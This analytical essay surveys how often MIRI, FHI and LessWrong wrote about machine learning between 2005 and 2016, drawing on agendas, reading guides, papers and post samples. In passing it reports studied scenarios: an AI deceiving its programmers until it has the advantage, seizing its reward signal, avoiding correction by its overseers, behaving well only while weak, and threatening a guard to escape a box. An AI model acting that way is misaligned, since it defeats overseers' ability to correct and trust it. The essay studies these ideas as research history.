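| Value learning | How could an agent learn what people want? | 4 | 3 |
| Total | | 15 | 4 |

(Own count of the labelled problems. "About learning" follows the standard of the broad count, so idealised learners qualify.)

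The first four topics all belong to the first challenge, and they fill about half of the report. Only one of them, realistic world models, has much to do with learning. It takes in the problem of Soares's 2015 report on world models, a learner that is part of the world it studies. Soares and Fallenstein's nearest model for a solution is a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It gives an agent π the score

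Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ,

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there. As in Solomonoff induction, simple environments count for most.

Soares and Fallenstein find the measure insightful but think it favours the wrong agents. The measure's formula bases reward on what the agent observes, so an agent can score well by seizing control of its own observations. They add that punishing a reinforcement learner for trying this would only teach it to deceive its programmers until it had the advantage. This is a strong claim about a kind of machine learning already in use, and they support it with a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* rather than an experiment.

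Value learning is closer to what engineers were doing. Suppose programmers show an agent many scenes of happy people, labelled good, and many of suffering people, labelled bad. The simplest rule that fits the labels may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, in which case the agent might start building smiling mechanical dolls. Soares and Fallenstein want a system that notices what its examples leave open (here, whether the smiling things have to be people) and asks. It would also need to know which gaps matter, because nobody wants to spend weeks answering questions about minor ones, such as whether people care about a breeze. They acknowledge that the problem of ambiguous examples, which the tank story also illustrates, is not unique to value learning.

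Another problem in the same group is how to turn raw sense data into a multi-level model of the world. By 2014 deep networks were well known for doing something like this with images. Their early layers respond to edges, and later ones to parts of objects. Soares and Fallenstein don't cite that work, and refer the reader to Soares's report on value learning for discussion.

Four problems out of 15 is 27 per cent, about twice the broad share of MIRI's technical papers from 2013 to 2015. Soares and Fallenstein cite 56 works in the agenda, of which two (4 per cent) fit the narrow count and eight (14 per cent) fit the broad count (own count, counting each author-and-date label in the text as one work). These shares, however, are almost the same as those for the papers. None of the 56 works is about neural networks.

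One of the two narrow works is Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which Soares and Fallenstein consider a good start. The other gets in only because the rule is generous. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best designs of each generation and varies them, to produce a circuit that would oscillate. The winning circuit used tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from computers nearby. Soares and Fallenstein tell the story as a warning that a powerful search may find solutions its designers never imagined. (The other six works in the broad count are one each by Solomonoff, Hutter, and Legg and Hutter, a blog post by Rob Bensinger on learners that are part of their own world, and two of Soares's reports.)

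Soares followed the agenda with an annotated bibliography, which MIRI (2015) released on 5 February to guide readers to the state of the art in the same six areas. It lists the references for each area in a good order for learning the subject. MIRI said these were "by no means the only six topics" that mattered, but a student who wanted to work on machine learning would have found it mainly under one of the six headings.

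These documents reached people in mainstream AI. A commenter on Soares's post about the bibliography, *MIRI's technical agenda* (2015), points out that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, had cited the agenda and its six supporting papers. The citations were in a list of research priorities that accompanied a widely publicised open letter on AI.

### What MIRI told students to read

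MIRI's advice to would-be researchers went through several versions, and machine learning was in the earliest of them.

| Version | Machine learning | Other works on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Course list, 2013 | One of at least a dozen subjects | A general textbook, and Hutter's book on AIXI |
| Research guide, 2014, as first posted | None | No textbook |
| The same guide, soon afterwards | None | The general textbook again, near the bottom |
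| Current guide | Sixth of seven basic subjects | A heading for AI, in seventh place |

Louie Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness* (2013) was for people who hoped to work on "Friendly AI", MIRI's name at the time for an AI that could be relied on to benefit humanity. A comment written partly on Helm's behalf describes this as "mostly a math problem, not a programming problem". The work was to turn vague questions about reasoning and choice into mathematics and then solve them. Still, Helm recommended a good deal of computer science, including machine learning, algorithms, functional programming, numerical analysis, and quantum and parallel computing.

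All six subjects disappeared when Soares replaced the list with his *MIRI research guide* (2014). Its four basic subjects are set theory, computation and logic, probability theory, and probabilistic graphical models. Under "other tools" it lists seven more, which are discrete mathematics, linear algebra, type theory, category theory, topology, computability and complexity, and program verification. None of these 11 headings is machine learning (own count, leaving out the reading for particular research topics and the general books on why the work matters). The closest is probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. The textbook Soares recommends for these has a long part on learning them from data, but he recommends it for inference, which means drawing conclusions from an existing model.

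Soares also lists seven readings on value learning, including Dewey's paper, a doctoral thesis on moral uncertainty, and a proposal to treat competing moral views like parties in a parliament. None describes a method that engineers used, and the list omits Ng and Russell's paper. Soares writes that value learning dominates public discussion of Friendly AI but that MIRI found it "somewhat less approachable" than other problems. This helps explain why MIRI produced so little on value learning, the topic that would have brought it closest to machine learning.

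Readers immediately noticed the missing subjects. Soares replied that Helm had listed whatever seemed useful or somewhat relevant, before MIRI turned to technical questions, while he had listed only what people needed to understand the research MIRI was doing. He wrote that knowing what modern AI could do was nice but had little bearing on the open problems.

That is a fair reason to leave machine learning out of the basics, but it doesn't explain why it is missing from the "other tools". Soares says in the guide that nobody needed these to understand MIRI's research. He included them because a good grasp of any of them might help someone do new work. In 2014 they included topology and category theory but not machine learning. Soares apologised to one critic for how the omission had come across, and said he might add the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, to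 the optional subjects. The book was soon back on the list.

The guide was also recruitment advice. Soares describes studying its contents and then attending workshops as perhaps the shortest path to a job as a MIRI researcher, and that path did not require training a machine learning model.

### What belonged on the forum

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI opened in 2015, allowed some discussion of machine learning. At its launch, one critic complained that there was nowhere to discuss practical AI and safety together. He was told that the forum could not be about the latest AI techniques, because its purpose was to prepare for safety research that would still work on an AI smarter than people. A post arguing, with reasons, that deep learning systems could or could not learn human values would definitely be on topic, but a post on how well deep learning was doing at the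 field's standard tasks would not.

The critic's example was a recommendation engine that shows whisky advertisements to alcoholics. He thought building an engine that respected its makers' values would be useful immediately and would teach researchers something about the larger problem. The reply was that this too would be on topic, as a small-scale test of value learning that might show the strengths and weaknesses of methods like inverse reinforcement learning.

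The forum's rule excluded work on making learning systems more capable but allowed work on making them safe. A machine learning researcher interested in safety could have posted there, whether or not many did, so the rule isn't evidence that MIRI wanted to keep machine learning out.

### Why foundations came first

MIRI justifies this by an analogy with chess. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows from the one before, but no move in a game follows with necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly. It would list every legal move, every reply and so on until all the games had ended, then work backwards from the results to find the best first move.

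No computer can do this for a full game of chess, because there are too many positions. But Soares and Fallenstein say the idea made practical chess programs possible to understand, since a programmer could now say what the programs' shortcuts were meant to approximate. They want AI in general to develop the same way, starting with a precise statement of what it would mean for a powerful agent to behave well, even if only an impossibly large computer could satisfy it, and then moving to practical methods.

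A supporter of this approach made it more concrete at the forum's launch, suggesting that researchers could first design a safe AI around Solomonoff induction, then ask whether a practical method, such as deep learning, predicted well enough to replace it. On this plan, it hardly matters at the start which practical method turns out to work best. Soares and Fallenstein similarly say that understanding these problems will help whether smarter-than-human systems arrive in ten years or a hundred.

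They also give two reasons unrelated to chess. The first is that advanced AI systems could take over some of the research, so people should concentrate on what they can't safely hand over. A system would have an incentive to improve its vision or its grasp of language, but a system with an incentive to deceive its makers can't be trusted to solve the problem of deception. The second is that they wanted to work on problems few others were studying. They left out program verification, which they call absolutely crucial, because plenty of people already studied it.

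In the discussion of his guide, Soares said he expected knowledge of modern AI algorithms to become crucial at some point, but thought the field hadn't reached that point yet. He agreed that other approaches would make more use of existing AI, and mentioned that Stuart Russell and Nick Hay were exploring some. He pointed out that MIRI had only three full-time researchers on the problem and couldn't try everything.

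### Does this answer the charge of neglect?

MIRI publicly chose to work on logic and idealised agents, and its publications from 2013 to 2015 were mostly on those subjects. That choice explains the numbers for those years quite well. Soares even warns newcomers in his guide that the research is mainly mathematics, "as opposed to software engineering or machine learning, as many expect". Critics who say that MIRI didn't notice machine learning are wrong about these years.

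This reason is much weaker for the years before 2013, because almost nothing MIRI wrote then was the groundwork that the agenda describes. MIRI had barely begun that groundwork in 2010, so it doesn't justify the lack of machine learning papers that year.

Whether this was a good choice depends on the chess analogy, and readers of Soares's guide found weaknesses in it. Kaj Sotala pointed out that Shannon knew the rules of chess, even if he may have ignored the chess programs of his day. A mathematician who tried to solve all games at once, including football and tag, would probably have got nowhere. Sotala thought MIRI could make a similar mistake. Much of its work assumed that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and practical research might one day show that this is the wrong way to think about decisions. Researchers who weren't following the practical research would then keep working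 on the wrong problem. Soares himself put the chance that the assumption would prove inadequate at about 15 per cent. He replied to Sotala that researchers did need to understand computers and logic, but that modern AI was less like the rules of chess than like the programming languages of the 1950s, which Shannon hadn't needed.

Another critic, who was trying to build a general AI in his spare time, borrowed an argument from search algorithms. If a solution is six steps away and each step offers ten choices, a search from the start may have to check a million paths. Two searches, one forward from the start and one backward from the goal, need only go three steps each and check about two thousand paths in total. He thought MIRI should work on theory and real systems at the same time and let each guide the other. Soares answered that MIRI was still trying to define a "friendly" system exactly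 and wasn't yet searching for a design. Until it had that definition, he said, it had no goal to search back from.

This is a reasonable answer, but it assumes that one can define the goal without looking at real systems. Someone in the same discussion told a story about a friend in graduate school who had drawn up axioms for an idealised version of some problems in physics and proved that any theory obeying them would have many useful properties. His adviser then showed him that only the trivial theory obeyed them. Contact with real cases is the usual protection against this kind of failure, though the story doesn't show that MIRI's mathematics was empty. A reader of the agenda made a related objection in *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the thread where MIRI invited comments. He doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and found even a primitive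 prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

The defence is weakest where the agenda is already about training data. One can study decision theory without knowing any machine learning, but it is much harder to justify asking how a system could notice gaps in its training examples, or build layered models from raw data, without consulting the people who worked on such questions every day. The preference for neglected problems does not count against machine learning either. The field was crowded, but few people in 2014 were working on what might go wrong with very capable learning systems. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that far more effort was going into making AI capable than into aligning it with human interests.

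Soares's forecast makes the choice look even riskier. He gave a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 150 years for the arrival of general AI, with a mean of about 50. He didn't want a strategy that would be too late half the time, so he thought MIRI should aim to be ready in 20 to 30 years. Shannon's paper came out 47 years before a computer beat the world chess champion. If practice had to follow theory in the same way, MIRI's schedule left little time for it.

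### The agenda of 2016

MIRI added a second agenda in 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Taylor (2016) sets out eight research areas in it and notes that many of them already interested the wider machine learning community. Some are about giving a system the right objective, and others are about avoiding large side effects and bad incentives even if the objective is slightly wrong.

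Taylor takes both aims from Soares and Fallenstein. These aims correspond to the last two topics in the table of the 2014 agenda, value learning and error tolerance, which had 7 of the 15 problems, including three of the four about learning. She didn't build her eight areas around the other four topics, on which MIRI had done most of its mathematics. So the new agenda was partly a change of emphasis, in which MIRI made a separate plan for the part of its old one that was closest to machine learning. But the new agenda's title named machine learning systems as the thing to align, which the 2014 title had not.

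The old agenda continued alongside the new one under the name "agent foundations", and Soares changed his reading advice to cover both. The current version of *A Guide to MIRI's Research* recommends Andrew Ng's online machine learning course and a textbook on machine learning theory, and says that knowledge of modern AI is important for putting MIRI's work in context. Soares says he has only lightly updated the guide since 2015, but its headings for statistics and machine learning aren't reliable evidence about the earlier period. The statistics heading, just above the machine learning one, refers to the 2016 agenda, so it can't be older than that. The machine learning heading is undated, and neither heading was in the guide Soares first posted in 2014.

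## FHI's reports, papers and books, 2005 to 2015

FHI did little work on AI of any kind in its first five years. When its researchers took the subject up, they wrote about it mostly as philosophers and forecasters. They began to publish on learning agents only in 2014 and 2015. Unlike MIRI, FHI had not postponed machine learning in order to do the mathematics first.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* page is the easiest record to count. It collects work that FHI released only as technical reports or on its own website, or that had become hard to find elsewhere. The page lists 13 numbered technical reports dated 2008 to 2015 and eight other pieces dated 2013 to 2015. Of these 21 works, one (4.8 per cent) fits the narrow count and three (14.3 per cent) fit the broad count. Seven of the 21 are about AI, excluding brain emulation (copying a brain into software), so the narrow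 count covers one in seven of the AI works and the broad count covers three in seven (own count).

All three works date from 2015. Neither count includes any of the 15 earlier pieces, which cover subjects such as the odds of global catastrophe, military drones, and how many backup copies something needs to survive forever. An older list of the Future of Humanity Institute's reports leaves out two of the 13, but neither of those is about machine learning.

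### Three papers from 2015

The one narrow paper is about a problem that comes up whenever a reinforcement learner has to judge one way of behaving while it behaves in another. For example, a robot that explores a building partly at random may need to know how well it would do if it always took the most promising turning. The usual solution is to give some runs more weight than others. The learner gives each run the weight

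w = Π π(a given s) / ρ(a given s), multiplied over the steps of the run,

where π is the policy it wants to judge, ρ is the policy it actually follows, and a is the action that it took in situation s. If the robot took a turning that it had a one in ten chance of taking, and π would take that turning half the time, the run counts five times.

Earlier proofs showed that this works if ρ stays the same. In *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, Armstrong asks what happens if ρ changes between runs. In his example, the learner chooses between an action that loses one point and another that loses three. The policy π picks each half the time, so its true value is −2. In run n, the learner follows π with probability 1/(n log n) and otherwise takes the three-point loss. It still takes the one-point loss infinitely often, but each time it does, that run has a weight of n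 log n, which outweighs the ordinary runs before it. In one version of the algorithm, the estimate then jumps to nearly −1, so it never converges to −2. Armstrong proves that if the probability falls more slowly, as 1/log n, the estimate converges to the true value.

Armstrong takes the algorithm from a standard textbook and does no experiments, but the paper counts because the rule includes papers that analyse a method practitioners used. It is a much clearer case than the concept learning paper on MIRI's list, and it doesn't discuss AI risk. Armstrong gave both FHI and MIRI as his affiliations, but MIRI doesn't list the paper. Including it would have doubled MIRI's narrow count.

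Armstrong's other 2015 paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, is about risk and considers an ideal learner. This agent learns its values as it goes along, so it might try to influence what it learns. Armstrong borrows an example from the comedian Eddie Izzard. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, thinks cake and death are equally likely to be good, and can ask its programmers which is right. If it judges outcomes by its current uncertain values, the cake is worth 0.5 points and the three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up choosing either, for an average of 1 point. It therefore chooses the deaths without asking, because it expects 1.5 points from them.

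The agent could instead rate each outcome by the values it would have by then. This removes the first problem, but an agent that can predict the answer still has a reason to avoid hearing it. If it knows that the programmers will say "cake", it expects one point from asking and 1.5 from staying ignorant. Armstrong therefore adds a condition. For every set of values u, every fact h and every action a,

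E[P(u is correct, given h and a)] = P(u is correct, given h),

which means that the agent can't expect any action of its own to push its moral beliefs in a particular direction. He concedes that it isn't clear how to design such an agent, and also describes a cruder one that receives just enough compensation when its goal changes to make it indifferent to the change. Armstrong compares value learning to machine learning in his introduction, but everything after that is about a perfect calculator of expected utility. The paper belongs in the broad count only.

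Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer who had joined FHI in 2011, came closer to the deep learning of the day. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he assumes that somebody already has a self-improving AI whose inner workings nobody understands. He suggests telling it to produce the shortest program that can still learn as well as it does ("MDL" stands for minimum description length). Such a program would leave out vocabulary, history and long-range plans about the outside world, because learning in general requires none of these. Engineers could then teach each copy of the program one narrow subject, such as hypersonic aircraft design, without teaching it about politics or human language.

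Drexler argues that this fits existing practice. A deep learning system can have a compact specification and contain very little before training, then contain megabytes of numbers that nobody can read afterwards. The ability to learn is already separate from the knowledge, and he wants to keep them separate in more powerful systems. He spends only half a page on this. His learner is a hypothetical superintelligence, so the report is either broad or a mention, and the tie-break puts it in the broad count.

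Anders Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) is also in the archive. It counts as "none" because it simulates how a technology might develop, and nothing in it learns. A careless search would group it with Armstrong's first paper, in which an agent learns from samples of its own experience, because "Monte Carlo" describes any calculation that uses random samples.

### How AI ranked among FHI's subjects

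The archive is a poor guide to what FHI mostly did. None of the 21 works is about human enhancement, a major subject in FHI's early years, because FHI published that work elsewhere. According to Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), FHI's first big project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of enhancement, from 2006 to 2008. At the time FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They talked about the danger from AI, but it wasn't yet a core part of their research.

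According to Sandberg, this changed around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. It hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to do technical work on AI safety in 2011 and 2012.

A much longer publication list from the Future of Humanity Institute shows the same change.

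| Years | Entries | About AI | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | 119 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 2011–2013 | 30 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | 20 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 192 | 37 | 6 (3.1%) | 8 (4.2%) |

(Own count of every entry dated 2005 to 2015, including duplicates and reissues, coded by title except for the three papers described above. Anything in either count is also "about AI".)

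AI made up 6 per cent of the entries up to 2010 and 41 per cent afterwards. Over the whole period it was the second most common topic, after human enhancement, life extension and transhumanism, which together had slightly more than 40 entries. About 15 entries were on catastrophic risk, a dozen on anthropics (how to reason from the fact that one exists) or the idea that people live in a computer simulation, and a handful on brain emulation. As a separate topic, machine learning would rank between brain emulation and anthropics.

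Of FHI's 37 works on AI, 6 (16 per cent) were about machine learning by the narrow count and 8 (22 per cent) by the broad count. Both shares are below the 30 to 50 per cent estimated for AI research as a whole. More surprisingly, FHI's narrow share is much higher than MIRI's, which was 1 in 80.

That comparison depends heavily on Owain Evans, whose work makes up four of the six narrow entries. Two are papers from 2009 and 2010 with the MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum about inferring people's goals and preferences, and a third is Evans's doctoral thesis at MIT. They are there because FHI's list includes work that its researchers did elsewhere. Only the fourth, a 2015 workshop paper called *Learning the preferences of bounded agents*, looks like part of a research programme at FHI. Without all four, the narrow share falls to 2 of 33. The remaining two are Armstrong's paper on varying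 policies and Dewey's *Reinforcement learning and the reward engineering principle* (2014). Dewey argues that designing good rewards becomes both harder and more important as reinforcement learners become more capable.

The earlier work listed also includes seven items by Sandberg from 2000 to 2004 on computer models of memory, such as *A Bayesian attractor network with incremental learning*. They are too early to count, since FHI didn't exist yet, but they show that one of its longest-serving researchers had published on neural networks that learn before he went there to write about the ethics of enhancement.

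*The future of employment* (2013) is the best-known use of machine learning on the list, but it is in neither count. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, marked 70 occupations by hand as open to automation or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier on these and used it to rate 702 occupations, which led to the estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk. The paper applies ordinary machine learning competently, but its main subject is jobs, and the counts are based on each work's main subject. Including it would raise the narrow count to seven.

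The list is far from complete. Sandberg reports that FHI produced 108 publications from November 2005 to July 2007, made up of 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, five books, and 20 reprints and translations. The list has only 69 entries for all of 2005 to 2007. It also leaves out several later papers by Sandberg and others on drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic love. It is unlikely to be missing many machine learning papers, though, because Sandberg had good reason to mention them. His examples of FHI's ideas for making AI safe up to 2015 are about confining an AI, making it indifferent to certain facts, and getting it to accept correction. The examples in which a program learns from human choices, or a person supervises a reinforcement learner, all date from 2017.

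### Machine learning in *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* is only one entry on the list, but it was widely read. Bostrom writes in the preface that his argument doesn't depend on AI being close to a breakthrough. Only the first couple of chapters are about how and when powerful AI might arrive, and the rest are about what would happen then. The book is classified by its main subject, so it counts as a mention.

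Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has fairly substantial passages on machine learning. Chapter 1, on the history of AI, describes how neural networks and genetic algorithms revived hopes for the field after the disappointments of logic-based systems, partly because they broke down less easily when conditions changed. It also describes an ideal Bayesian learner related to AIXI. In chapter 2, Bostrom says that an AI with general intelligence would need to have learning at the core of its design, not added on later. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that FHI expected programmers to write such a mind by hand.

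The later chapters treat learning systems mostly as a source of trouble. In a story in Chapter 8, driverless vehicles crash less often as their software improves, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Bostrom thinks this lesson could be fatal, because a sufficiently clever system would behave well while it was weak, whatever its real goals. If he is right, good test results are poor evidence of safety, and machine learning engineers check nearly everything by testing. He argues from what a clever agent would have reason to do, and he had no example of a trained system that had done it. Chapter 10 has the story of the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals, which Soares and Fallenstein also used as a warning.

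Chapter 12 is the most concerned with learning. In it, Bostrom goes through eight ways of giving an AI its values. He considers one of them, reinforcement learning, unpromising for much the same reason as Soares and Fallenstein: a capable enough system could seize control of its own reward signal. He has more hope for value learning, which he explains by imagining a set of values written down and sealed in an envelope. The AI's goal is to follow those values, so it has a reason to find out what they are, and meanwhile it acts on its best guess. Bostrom takes the mathematics for this from Dewey, whose paper is in MIRI's broad count.

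If each of the 15 chapters of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) counted as a separate work, only chapter 12 would be in the broad count and none would be in the narrow count (own count). The book explains why it is dangerous to give a superintelligence a reward signal, but it covers very little about how neural networks were trained, which Bostrom wasn't trying to teach. It suggests that he had thought about learning systems but didn't work on them.

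### What happens if the cut-off moves

Conference papers come out months after the research is done, so a count that stops at the end of 2015 may miss work from that year. The most obvious candidate is *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents*, which Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman presented at a major AI conference in February 2016.

Programs that infer what people want from what they do usually assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wanted a program that could allow for systematic mistakes. If a man sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, a simple program infers that he prefers doughnuts. Theirs also allows for the possibility that he planned to eat well and gave in to temptation, or that he didn't know about a better route, and it uses Bayesian inference to weigh these explanations.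 The work plainly belongs in the narrow count, and most of it must have been done in 2015. But the three also wrote the 2015 workshop paper on bounded agents, so the count already includes an early version of the project.

Including all of 2016 adds 18 entries, of which two fit the narrow count and five the broad count (own count). One of the two narrow entries is *Safely interruptible agents*, by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, about how to interrupt a reinforcement learner without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. This problem may also be why Armstrong had been studying learners that judge one policy while following another, since such learners needn't treat an interruption as part of the behaviour they are judging.

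The broad share was 4 per cent in 2014, 25 per cent in 2015 and 28 per cent in 2016. The change on FHI's list therefore came in 2015, a year before the date critics usually give. Moving the cut-off to the end of 2016 would raise the broad share for the whole period only from 4.2 to 6.2 per cent, because more than half the entries date from before 2011, when FHI wrote mainly about other things.

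## What LessWrong posts were about, 2009 to 2015

LessWrong has no publication list like MIRI's or FHI's, and nobody seems to have published a count of its posts about AI or machine learning for any year before 2016. The published statistics cover traffic and activity but don't sort posts by subject. *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* reports 52.2 million page views and 19.7 million visits, and *History of LessWrong* has graphs of how many people posted and commented.

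A small hand count suggests that AI was a minor subject on the site and that practical machine learning was rarely discussed. Of 200 well-rated posts from 2010 and 2014, 14 are about AI, and none is about a learning method that engineers used.

### The first nine weeks

When LessWrong began, Yudkowsky banned discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009, according to the site's own account. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first public version of the site to 26 February 2009. The singularity is the idea that smarter-than-human machines will abruptly transform the world, and artificial general intelligence means AI that can do any kind of intellectual work people can. Members called these "The Topics that Must Not be Named", and MIRI became the institute that must not be named. Yudkowsky had just written a long run of posts about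 AI on Overcoming Bias, and he didn't want the new site to drift towards the same subject before it was established.

People on LessWrong wrote about thinking. *2009 Articles*, a list on the site's old wiki, includes early posts on checklists, blind peer review, self-deception and Moore's paradox (the oddity of saying "it's raining, but I don't believe it"). The top-rated post of April 2009 is *Generalizing From One Example*, about the mistake of assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. The next two are a post arguing that extreme rationality isn't that great and one about how online communities decay if nobody removes bad members.

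The rule did cut short at least one conversation about machine learning. A commenter predicted that AI would run on large-scale statistics and memorisation, that logic would be almost irrelevant to it, and that computer science, with its emphasis on proofs, was nearly the worst training for studying it. The prediction describes the AI of the 2020s pretty well. Another reader told the commenter to stop, because such topics had to wait until May.

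But the moratorium can't explain much about the period as a whole. It lasted about nine weeks, less than 3 per cent of the time from the site's launch to the end of 2015. It also didn't cover machine learning as such, so a post about spam filters would have been allowed. And AI didn't become a major topic once the rule lapsed. Only three of the 100 best-rated posts of 2010 are about it.

### Tags and keywords

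LessWrong's machine learning tag is an unreliable way to count posts on the subject from 2009 to 2015. The site added tags years after 2015, so a tag on an older post reflects a later reader's judgment. Someone tagging a 2011 post in 2021, knowing how deep learning turned out, may see a connection to machine learning that the writer never had in mind, which would inflate the count. Taggers are also more likely to tag famous posts than obscure ones, which would lower it. It's hard to say which bias is larger.

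Labels from the time would be better. The LessWrong wiki's lists of articles have a column for the concepts in each post, but the column is blank for many posts in *2009 Articles*, and *2010 Articles* is marked as still in progress. The column was mainly meant for tracking which ideas still needed a wiki page, so its labels are terms like "Debiasing" and "Wireheading" (stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly), which don't help in finding posts on classifiers.

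Keyword searches are quick and easy to repeat, but they miss relevant posts and return irrelevant ones. Among the 200 titles in the hand count below, a search for "AI" finds only four of the 14 posts about AI. It misses, for instance, *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* and *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, where CEV stands for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. A search for "network", intended to find posts about neural networks, returns only *Business Networking through LessWrong*.

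Searching the full text would recover many of the missing posts, but it would also return every post that mentions AI in passing, and LessWrong's writers often used imaginary AIs as examples. When a subject is rare, even a small rate of false hits can produce more false hits than real ones. If 100 out of 10,000 posts are about machine learning, and a search finds 80 of them but also picks out 5 per cent of the other 9,900 by mistake, it returns 575 posts, of which 495 are wrong. That total is almost six times the true number.

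### Letting a computer sort the texts

A more sophisticated method is to have a program group similar texts. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) did this for research on how to make AI do what people want. They gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site for such research, and 707 papers from arXiv, along with blogs, books, newsletter summaries, wiki entries, and transcripts of talks and interviews. They also downloaded 28,259 LessWrong posts (28,252 in their table of sources), excluding meetup announcements.

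For each text they took the title and the abstract, or the first few paragraphs if it was a post without one. A language model turned this into a list of 768 numbers, which one can think of as the text's position in a space with 768 dimensions, where texts on similar subjects are close together. They then used a standard method called k-means. It starts with k points in the space, in this case five, and assigns every text to the nearest one. It moves each point to the average position of its texts, assigns all the texts again, and repeats this until nothing changes. The aim is to make the following sum as small as possible:

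Σ |x − c(x)|², summed over all texts x,

where x is the position of a text and c(x) is the centre of its group.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested names for the program's five groups based on who had written most in each. "Agent alignment" is mostly about reinforcement learning. "Tool alignment" is about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. The other three are "alignment foundations", "value alignment" and "AI governance". The researchers found that the field began with alignment foundations, the group closest to MIRI's work on logic and idealised agents. That is consistent with MIRI's publication list.

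These findings are weak evidence about LessWrong before 2016, although one of the paper's headings refers to growth "from 2012 to 2022". Kirchner and colleagues measured growth and formed their groups using only the Alignment Forum and arXiv. They used the LessWrong posts as a baseline of ordinary text to compare with the research, and their published analysis doesn't divide those posts by subject or year. The posts also run up to March 2022, so the total includes more than six years of posts from after 2015. The paper reports growth from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, but part of that rise came from the launch of the Alignment Forum in 2018, which gave people somewhere to post.

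Kirchner and colleagues released their data, so somebody could run the same program on the early LessWrong posts. The result would need careful reading because, as they acknowledge, the choice of five groups is partly subjective and two texts can be close together without using similar methods. For example, a post that ridicules neural networks might well be placed close to one that explains how to train them.

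To find relevant papers they had missed, they also trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the papers those cited. Given one of each, it ranks the alignment paper higher about three times out of four. That is useful for drawing up a reading list, but the classifier would have the same problem as the keyword search with a subject as rare as machine learning was on early LessWrong.

### A count of 200 posts

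The remaining method is to read the titles, which is slow but unlikely to produce large errors. The sample is four blocks of 50 posts, ranked by score within their year, from copies of the site made in 2025. The blocks for 2010 are ranks 1 to 50 and 51 to 100, and those for 2014 are ranks 1 to 50 and 101 to 150.

| Posts | Number | About AI | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, ranks 1–50 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
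| 2010, ranks 51–100 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014, ranks 1–50 | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014, ranks 101–150 | 50 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 14 (7%) | 0 | 2 (1%) |

(Own count, coded by title. The denominator is all posts in the four blocks, including surveys and announcements.)

The great majority of the posts are about how to think and how to live. The highest-rated post of 2010 is *Eight Short Studies On Excuses*, with 852 points. The top three posts of 2014 are about statistics (why the people who are best at one thing are rarely the best at a related one), a style of conversation, and ways to live longer.

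Most of the posts on AI required no knowledge of how anyone was building it. In *The AI in a box boxes you* (2010), Armstrong imagines an AI that threatens to simulate and torture millions of copies of its guard unless he lets it out. Of the 11 posts from 2014, one is about AI in a Hollywood film, one is about AI in a television detective series, and another reports Elon Musk's guess about when general AI would arrive.

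The two posts in the broad count are Rob Bensinger's *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, with 51 points, and Soares's *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, with 50. Both are about idealised learners that treat themselves as outside the world they study, a problem Soares also addressed in his reports for MIRI. Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse*, in the top 50 for 2014, belongs to the same series, and a coder who read the whole post would probably count it as a third.

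Titles can mislead in other ways. *How to pick your categories* (2010) could be about the philosophy of language or about clustering, a machine learning method. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) might count as a fourth AI post for that year. A few such changes would matter for the narrow count, where one extra post can raise the total from zero to one, but they couldn't make machine learning a common subject.

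On the broad count, 2 of the 14 posts about AI were about machine learning, or about 14 per cent, which is close to MIRI's 11 per cent. None were on the narrow count, but 14 posts is a small sample. If one AI post in ten had been about practical machine learning, a random draw of 14 would still miss them all 23 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 14). If the true figure had been 30 per cent, the low end of the estimate for AI research as a whole, the chance would be less than 1 per cent (0.7 to the power of 14). Posts about practical machine learning may therefore have been rare rather than absent, but it is unlikely that machine learning was as common a subject in LessWrong's well-rated AI posts as in the field.

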